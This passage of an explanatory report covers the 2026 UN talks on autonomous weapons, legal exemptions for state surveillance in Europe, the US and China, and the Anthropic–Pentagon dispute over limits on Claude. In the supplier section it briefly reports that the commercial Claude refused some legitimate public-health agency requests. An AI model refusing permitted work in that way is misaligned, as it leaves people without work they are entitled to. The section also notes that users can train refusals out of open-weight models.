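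The largest cuts came on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, the same report said they also removed requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably and for armies to consider ethics. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, nearly twice the size of most delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Xinhua has an interest in embarrassing Washington, but Austria complained at a UN meeting the following week that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

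The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains provisions similar to several of the deleted ones, so American diplomats were resisting an international version of rules their own military already had. Trump had ordered a rewrite of those rules in June, and an international text, even a non-binding one, would have made it more awkward to weaken them.

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, the US delegate spoke more favourably of the report, calling it a collective success. The delegate said the group had run out of time on some questions, such as when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it. That question is hard because software can change every week, and France, which was more open to a treaty, also listed it among the subjects that needed more work. But lack of time doesn't explain why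 negotiators removed requirements that were already in the draft.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. A group led by Ireland wanted negotiators to meet for 25 days in 2027 and finish a draft protocol that year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the main proposal changed over the week.

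| When | The proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly sets out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
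| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, presents the week as a defeat, but news agencies confirm how it ended. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized him to agree to any negotiations.

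The mandate gives the group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus. The parties didn't decide whether it would be legally binding. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the experts will write the provisions first and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference didn't adopt a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one, but it didn't rule out a treaty.

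Some headlines described this result as a collapse, and others as an open path. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. There was some progress, since for three years the experts could only formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are supposed to write the instrument itself. But any state that disliked a binding text in 2026 can block one in 2028. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

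### Who wants what

| Party | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary practice under existing law, with more expert work on how that law applies |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should decide how its people control these weapons |
| China | New rules are welcome, provided the parties to the convention agree on them by consensus |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol, negotiated within a year |
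| International Committee of the Red Cross | A treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and restricts the rest |
| Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition | The same kind of ban, outside the convention if necessary |

China's position is the hardest to interpret. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" but didn't say that they should be binding. China also defines these weapons so narrowly that a ban would restrict it little. As long as the United States and Russia block binding rules, China can sound more willing than the United States to accept them without having to promise more.

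Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different kinds of support. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) lists 130 countries that have expressed support for a binding instrument, though a country on that list may still object to a deadline. Some of the 130 aren't parties to the convention. The coalition counted 98 states at the November conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. More than 70 states had said they would negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and 50 backed the October call for a strict mandate.

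States have reason to block a protocol even if they could decline to join it, because a treaty can affect countries outside it. Allies that have signed may refuse to take part in operations that use a banned weapon, and buyers may stop purchasing it. Over many years, a widely accepted rule can become customary law and bind even the states that stayed out. Turkey stated in September that its agreement to the experts' text shouldn't count as accepting any such rule, and India warned against stigmatising new technology. Both evidently thought even a non-binding text might have consequences.

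American and Russian opposition is also hard to reconcile with the game theory of arms races. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, both sides prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, so both should want a treaty they could trust. The two governments may doubt that others would comply, or they may prefer to have the weapons even if their rivals have them too. None of the three games describes the second case. Russia's delegate gave some support to that explanation when he praised the "big advantages" of autonomous weapons and said he saw no convincing argument for more restrictions.

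### Is existing law enough?

Defenders of the existing law of war point out that it has no exception for software, and that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has the same duties as one who fires artillery. A weapon that can't comply with that law is already illegal, and they see no reason to ban one that can. Russia says autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. A treaty written in 2028 might also forbid a technique that turns out to protect civilians, or end up describing weapons that no longer exist.

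Under an American proposal, states would voluntarily tell each other how they test and review autonomous weapons, to build some trust. Military lawyers can begin these exchanges without waiting for parliaments to ratify anything, and the United States and Russia might take part. But because the exchanges are voluntary, a state can withhold information about its most worrying weapons, and the latest American rules on military AI have classified annexes.

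Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law was written on the assumption that a person would judge each attack. The proportionality rule doesn't specify who must weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, because only people could do it at the time. States now disagree about whether a person has to. This is the best argument for new law, because "existing law is enough" means different things to Pakistan, which thinks that law requires human control, and the United States, which doesn't. Austria warns that without a common rule, each country will apply its own interpretation.

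The Red Cross has made the most specific proposals. Its working paper, ICRC (2026), recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting all others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bridge or a petrol station becomes a lawful target only because of its location or how an army uses it, which may be hard for software to judge. The restriction on objects, unlike the ban on targeting people, would have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone.

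These rules would also have a military drawback. The autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in 2024 would have broken the ban even if no civilians were nearby. The Red Cross's reason is that a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. But Ukraine is fighting a larger army and can't always keep a link to its drones, so it would have to give up a weapon that may save its own soldiers. A treaty might address this problem by permitting such attacks in places that civilians have left and forbidding them elsewhere. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, instead wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people in practice as well as by design.

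A binding treaty without inspections would depend on each state reporting honestly about software that outsiders can't see. It would still be harder to undo than the Pentagon's directive, which Trump reopened with one memorandum, and it would give courts and military lawyers a text to cite against their own government. Voluntary practice helps states agree on tests and definitions, but it does little to protect a rule once a government decides that the rule slows it down too much.

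### Negotiating without the objectors

Campaigners now want to leave the consensus process. In *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Løvold called the process "dysfunctional" while the draft was still under discussion. Willing states could negotiate through the General Assembly, or outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

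The convention also has a way around the veto. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and the secretary-general must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the 128 parties, at least 65, agree. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and in September Panama suggested that states explore this route.

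That majority is less secure than it looks, because a state that is willing to negotiate if everyone agrees may not want to force a conference on the United States. South Africa, for example, wanted a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks outside the convention. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus, so opponents could still claim a veto over the final text.

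| | Consensus talks in Geneva | Treaty among willing states |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, along with most other military powers | Mainly states that already want rules |
| Who can stop it | Any party | No single state |
| Likely content | Existing law, general principles and whatever every state accepts | Clearer bans, possibly including weapons that target people |
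| Main weakness | It may produce nothing binding | It may not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons |

South Korea and India defend the Geneva talks because the major military powers take part in them. A treaty those powers ignore is a poor substitute if the aim is to change their behavior. A weak common text may at least give their officers a shared vocabulary, and Frederico Meyer, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, thought it would be terrible to leave the November conference with nothing. But the argument that a weak text is better than none would have applied to any text Russia was willing to accept, and it gives a state that wants no rules a reason to keep attending.

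The majority may also gain some leverage in Geneva by threatening to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Russia says that discussing these weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive, presumably because it couldn't block a decision there. If enough states prepared a separate negotiation for 2029, Russia and the United States would have to either accept firmer terms in 2028 or let other states write the rules without them.

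An outside treaty would matter most if it attracted countries that are building these weapons. Panama gives up little by renouncing autonomous drones, since it has no army. France, which is investing heavily in military AI, was among the 50 states that asked for a strict mandate in October, as were Germany and Italy. But France also told the September meeting that it would accept a different mandate if other states couldn't agree to negotiations, so it may not want to sign a treaty that leaves out the United States and Russia.

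## What the law forbids governments to do with data, and what it exempts

Government agencies normally have to obey their own country's courts, whereas a government can hold up a treaty in Geneva by refusing to agree to it. Getting a court order against an agency takes four things. A law has to forbid the practice, someone outside the agency has to be able to inspect it, someone needs standing (the right to bring a case), and a judge or regulator needs a remedy, such as the power to end a programme or have data deleted. All four were in place when judges stopped the IRS from sending addresses to ICE in bulk. A national security exemption removes the legal ban by taking defence, intelligence or security uses out of the law's scope. Secrecy often removes outside inspection and standing as well, because people can't challenge a search they never hear about.

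### Europe's bans and their exceptions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned several government uses of AI since February 2025. Under its ban on social scoring, an agency may not rate people over time by their behaviour or personality and then treat them worse in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. A housing office that moved families down its waiting list because of their parking fines would break this rule. The ban turns part of the norm against repurposing data into law, but only where a score leads to worse treatment.

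Another ban covers live face recognition by police in public places, where software compares every passing face with a watchlist. Police may still use it when strictly necessary to:

- find a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- locate a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

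Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start immediately and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Data protection authorities supervise police use, and anyone can complain to them. Each country decides how far regulators may fine its own public bodies, so the remedy is less certain.

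*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 rolled back nothing already in force, including these bans, and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten. But the amendments postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the uses affected. Those duties include testing, record-keeping, human oversight, and a rule that police generally need approval, within 48 hours at the latest, to search recorded footage for a suspect's face.

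The delay matters because the ban covers only live searches. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition against people who attend banned events, including Pride marches. Attending a banned march is far too minor an offence to justify a live search under the AI Act. But if police film the march and search the recording the next day, the ban doesn't apply, and the approval rule won't apply until December 2027. Marchers would have to rely on older data protection law, which allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

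The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs it. The reason, according to an EU document published by EU Monitor, is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. A government running something like the Xinjiang platform inside the EU would presumably call it counter-terrorism and claim this exclusion.

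The word "exclusively" limits that claim, since software that an intelligence service shares with ordinary police falls under the Act. The EU's highest court has also read the treaty clause narrowly. In 2020 it held that a British law ordering phone companies to hand bulk data to the intelligence agencies fell under EU law, because the measure imposed duties on companies. The same day, the court accepted that a government facing a serious threat to national security could make companies retain everyone's data for a limited time, subject to independent review.

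### A treaty that one party has ratified

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires parties to keep public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties are "not required" to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though they could choose to, and national defence is outside its scope.

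In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says the security clause in its Framework Convention on AI exempts an activity only as far as it relates to national security, and that ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. Exempt activities must still comply with human rights law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) therefore goes a little too far in calling the clause a blanket exemption. But the explanatory report isn't an authoritative interpretation, and under the convention, each government decides in the first instance what its security interests are.

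ECNL (2023), a civil society group, argued that the convention, then unfinished, did not need a national security exemption. Existing human rights treaties already let governments restrict rights for national security if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. This is a good argument, because a government that can meet those conditions loses little by having to show that it does.

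The convention isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Israel and Ukraine, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs all three ratifications from members.

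The older European Convention on Human Rights gives Europeans a stronger tool, because individuals can take a government to its court in Strasbourg. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures on social media, apparently with face recognition, and arrested him on the metro days later. The court ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe and no longer complied with the court's rulings, so Glukhin had no way to enforce the judgment.

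### When judges and regulators intervened

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud. It combined data such as work, benefits, tax and housing records, and flagged addresses for investigation, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because the law behind it didn't adequately protect privacy. The government had refused to reveal how the risk model worked, so the judges couldn't check it. Dutch law lets associations sue in the public interest, so privacy groups and a trade union could bring the case without finding someone SyRI had flagged.

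Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2023 against laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analysis across their databases. Hesse was already using Palantir software for this. The court objected that police could search large amounts of data, including data on people who had done nothing wrong, without evidence of a sufficiently specific danger. The people who sued could challenge the laws without proving that police had searched their records, because the laws might plausibly affect them. Hesse then rewrote its law and kept using the software.

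South Wales Police scanned crowds with live face recognition, covering perhaps 500,000 faces by the time of a court case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. Bridges had to base his case on having been near the cameras. He knew what to challenge because the force had put up notices and announced its deployments. Appeal judges ruled in 2020 that the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to send the cameras. The force later resumed scanning under tighter rules.

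A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to come forward. Sweden's data protection authority investigated the police after press reports that officers had used Clearview AI, an American app that searches billions of photographs collected from the internet. In 2021 the authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, and ordered them to ensure, as far as possible, that Clearview deleted the data they had sent it.

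All four systems served ordinary policing or welfare, where governments have to publish some information about their work. Only SyRI ended completely. The German and British cases mostly forced the authorities to write better rules. Those rules are worth having, but they leave the same cameras and databases in place for a later government.

### One search, three agencies

Suppose an EU country wants to find a man suspected of passing military secrets to a foreign power. It has one photograph of him and software that can compare it with live video of everyone walking past a camera. The law that applies depends on who runs the search and where.

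| | City police in a public square | Border agency in a passport hall | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The AI Act bans the search, because espionage isn't on its list of crimes | The ban doesn't cover border control points; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | The AI Act doesn't apply; national law and human rights law do |
| Inspector | Data protection authority | Data protection authority | Whatever body national law provides |
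| Who can bring a case | A passer-by who learns of the cameras | A traveller who learns of the scan | Often nobody, because nobody knows |
| Likely remedy | An order to stop and delete the data | An order to correct or delete the data | A secret ruling, or none |

The police could run the search if they had evidence that the man was about to kill someone or suspected him of sabotage, which is on the list. They could also avoid the restriction by asking the intelligence service to run the search for them. If the service passes on his location so that police can arrest him for a crime, the use is no longer exclusively for national security, and the AI Act should apply. But an outsider could establish this only from a log of who requested each search and what happened to the result.

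### Warrants, and data anyone can buy

The main American limit is the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant, meaning a judge's approval based on probable cause. Courts long held that people lose this protection for records they give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records, ruling that police generally need a warrant to get them. The FBI had linked Timothy Carpenter to a series of robberies using 127 days of records containing nearly 13,000 location points. The court said it was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security.

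The ruling concerned records that the government had forced a phone company to hand over. Agencies argue that buying similar data is different, because a data broker sells it willingly and anyone else could buy it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it didn't think it needed a warrant for purchased location data. It had searched such data from devices in the United States five times in two and a half years.

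An American agency that buys this data can arrest people in the United States. Foreign spies can't, although their ability to buy the same files is an argument for letting American agencies buy them too. The person whose phone produced the data has no more say over a sale to the government than over a court order, and usually doesn't find out about either. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate didn't take it up. In November 2026, Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) included another call to ban such purchases.

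### Section 702 after its repeal

To wiretap someone for intelligence purposes, American agencies normally have to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners abroad. The court approves the agencies' procedures once a year instead of approving each target, and American companies have to hand over the targets' calls and emails. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

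When Americans write to a target, the government collects their messages too. The FBI can then search for those Americans by name without showing a court any evidence of wrongdoing (Michigan Public, 2026). The government argues that the power works. By its own count, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected this way (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

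Congress nevertheless let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. In April the House had passed a three-year renewal with criminal penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement, and the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support then collapsed after Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked in mortgage regulation, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. Many members of Congress evidently worried more about who would use the power at home than about being unable to use it against foreign rivals.

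The lapse hasn't stopped the collection, because orders already issued remain valid until they expire. The court approved a year of surveillance in March, so it can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two Republican committee chairs have already asked the administration to identify other ways of collecting the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Agencies can also collect foreign communications outside the United States under a 1981 executive order, without court involvement. If Congress does nothing, some of the surveillance may therefore shift to executive orders, with less supervision.

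In mid-November, congressional leaders were still deciding whether to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Reformers preferred to wait for the new Congress in January, where they expected more support for a warrant rule. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) lists three Senate bills that would combine renewal with reforms.

Opponents of a warrant rule say the problem has largely gone away. Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, voted for a warrant requirement in 2024 but now thinks the roughly 56 other reforms from that year are enough, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The FBI's searches for Americans fell by about 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

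The same figures weaken the claim that warrants would take too long. The FBI would have needed about 330 a day in 2022, but only about 20 a day in 2025. If each application took ten hours, the 2025 total would require roughly 37 full-time staff. A better objection to requiring warrants is that the FBI often searches before it has probable cause, for example to find out whether a foreign hacker has attacked a particular company. A rule could exempt emergencies and searches for information about victims who consent, but still require a judge's approval when the person is a suspect.

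Individuals have struggled to challenge the programme in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case by lawyers, journalists and Amnesty International because they couldn't prove that the government had secretly intercepted their messages. Agron Hasbajrami got further because prosecutors eventually had to tell him that they had used Section 702 in his terrorism case. In a decision published in January 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for his messages had been unconstitutional, but she let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

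### The prohibited uses of 2024

Joe Biden's administration tried to write rules for national security uses of AI, which most laws exempt. In October 2024 it issued a memorandum with a framework that banned certain uses. These included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, and removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework also required human oversight and rigorous testing before AI could estimate how many civilians an attack would kill.

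The list supplied only the first of the four parts. Agencies policed themselves, and nobody outside them could sue over a violation. Trump's June 2026 replacement for the memorandum has a classified annex, so it is unclear how many of the prohibitions survive. Some hardly depended on the original memorandum, since the Constitution already forbids the government to punish people for their opinions. The ban on inferring religion from a face was more fragile, because it mostly restricted a technique that no other federal law clearly forbids.

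### China's data law and the state

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers state bodies as well as companies. Officials may collect only the data their legal duties require, and must normally tell people they are collecting it. Cameras that identify people in public places must serve public security and have visible signs, and nobody may use the images for another purpose without consent. As written, the law meets several of the five conditions for data for good.

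But officials needn't tell anyone if the law requires secrecy or if notice would hinder their work, and "public security" covers most of what the police want to do. When a state body breaks the law, the main remedy is an order from a higher state body to correct the problem, with discipline for those responsible. China has no data regulator independent of the Communist Party.

A 2017 Chinese law obliges every organisation and citizen to support and assist national intelligence work "in accordance with law". It also requires the intelligence services to respect people's rights, and police need internal approval to demand data from a company. American companies have to hand over data for intelligence purposes too, but they can challenge an order before judges who don't answer to the intelligence agencies, while Chinese companies have no comparable court.

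The law does protect people from companies. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a Hangzhou safari park that wanted to scan his face, and a court ordered the park to delete his data even before the new law took effect. In 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for how it handled data.

People have less protection from the state. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which barred them from travelling. Many of the customers wanted to protest because they couldn't withdraw their savings. An online outcry embarrassed the officials' superiors in the city government, who then punished five officials for repurposing health data. Uyghurs flagged by the Xinjiang platform could expect no such help, because there the officials' superiors had ordered the surveillance.

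### Why states want exemptions, and what could replace them

Governments have good reasons not to publish everything. A spy who learns which phones an agency can read will switch to another kind, and an ally may stop sharing intelligence if it could be disclosed in open court. Some threats also develop faster than a judge can rule. And a government that believes its rival's intelligence services face no legal limits will be reluctant to accept limits on its own.

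These are reasons for secrecy and for letting agencies act first in an emergency, but not for exempting them from independent review. A judge with a security clearance can read a secret file without revealing its contents to Beijing or Moscow. American law already lets the attorney general order an emergency wiretap and apply to the surveillance court within seven days, so agencies can act quickly without an exemption.

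The surveillance court has sometimes forced the government to change its practices. In 2011 its judge John Bates found that the National Security Agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year under Section 702, and that its procedures for handling them were unconstitutional. The agency tightened those procedures and later deleted the older data. But Bates learned of the problem only because the government disclosed it, three years after the programme began. The court usually hears only the government's side, although since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government.

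Britain deals with standing better. Anyone can complain to its Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proving that an agency watched them, and the tribunal examines the secret evidence itself. In 2015 it found that the intelligence agency GCHQ had kept Amnesty International's emails longer than its own rules allowed, and ordered GCHQ to destroy them. Most complainants lose, though, and the tribunal doesn't normally tell them whether an agency was watching them.

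AI makes oversight harder because a judge approving a scoring system has to know whom it flags by mistake, rather than just read one target's file. The overseer would need engineers, access to the logs, and the power to test the software and change the score at which it flags someone. It would also need members whom the government can't easily remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counter-terrorism programmes, leaving it without enough members to open new investigations. He couldn't have done the same to the surveillance court, whose judges are ordinary federal judges appointed for life.

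## Limits set by the companies that supply the technology

Companies make most of the advanced AI that governments use, and they can set conditions on its use that no legislature has enacted. A president can't dismiss a private company's directors, but he can stop buying from it. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a risk to national security, and the two sides are still in court.

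### What a supplier can control

A supplier can write limits into a contract or publish a usage policy that every customer must accept. It can also train a model to refuse some requests, monitor what customers ask for, and withdraw the service. How well these methods work depends on where the software runs. The supplier can monitor every request made through its own cloud, but may not be able to do so when a government runs its own copy on a classified network.

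| Method | Supplier's cloud | Classified or customer-owned network | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Binding, and the supplier may notice a breach | Binding, but someone else has to report a breach | At most a licence, which is very hard to enforce |
| Usage policy | The supplier can check requests against it | The supplier can't check | The same as for a contract |
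| Model training | Works, imperfectly | Works, imperfectly | Users can train the refusals away |
| Monitoring | Can flag or block requests | Any records stay with the customer | None |
| Withdrawal | The supplier can cut off access | The supplier can only withhold the next version | Impossible |

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the federal judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour, describes the classified arrangement. The government's version of Claude gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the scoring tool couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't read the requests, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

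Refusals trained into a model stay with it wherever it is deployed, but they distinguish poorly between acceptable and unacceptable uses. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. Training is also poorly suited to enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons, because a request to find the tanks in an image looks the same whether an officer will check the answer or a drone will act on it.

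### Google and Microsoft

In 2018 Google was helping Project Maven, the programme behind the later targeting system, to find objects in drone video. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so Google's exit may have delayed the programme but mainly changed who built it.

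Google dropped both pledges in February 2025, less than seven years after making them. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The pledges had cost Google little revenue while it had few military customers, and nobody outside the company could make it keep them.

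Microsoft went further than Google and withdrew a service that a military was already using. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. In September Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It cited its ban on mass surveillance of civilians and said it had relied on its own business records without reading the customer's data.

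This is good evidence that a supplier can enforce its terms against an army, but Microsoft acted only after journalists found the problem. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first article, weeks before the cut-off, and planned to use Amazon's instead. Microsoft had said in May that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, and it would have had no cloud service to switch off if the unit had kept the calls on its own machines.

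### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser rules than it gave other customers, and by January 2026 these allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining prohibitions didn't cover surveillance of foreigners, or software that recommends targets to a human who makes the decision, so Claude could be part of Maven without breaking them.

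The Pentagon had accepted these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a wider deployment of Claude, it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", a condition much like the one Hegseth's January strategy later imposed on all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

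Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it wasn't reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". A better model might resolve his objection to autonomous warfare, but it would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, saw a danger to operations. He said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations. But an exception might matter most in an emergency such as a missile attack, when commanders would not want to have to call a company.

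Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. He said the questions made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relays press reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

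Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Lin's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. These threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needed it.

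Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

He signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026), *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

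### Two courts and two laws

Each law had its own route through the courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, based on a 2010 act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
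| Why Hegseth acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The Pentagon may exclude Claude |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that Hegseth and Trump had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access models after they were installed, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It was left with only the argument that it no longer trusted the company.

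Lin struck down the designation under Section 3252, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling, and a week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist (Curi, 2026).

The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military AI during a war. In September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

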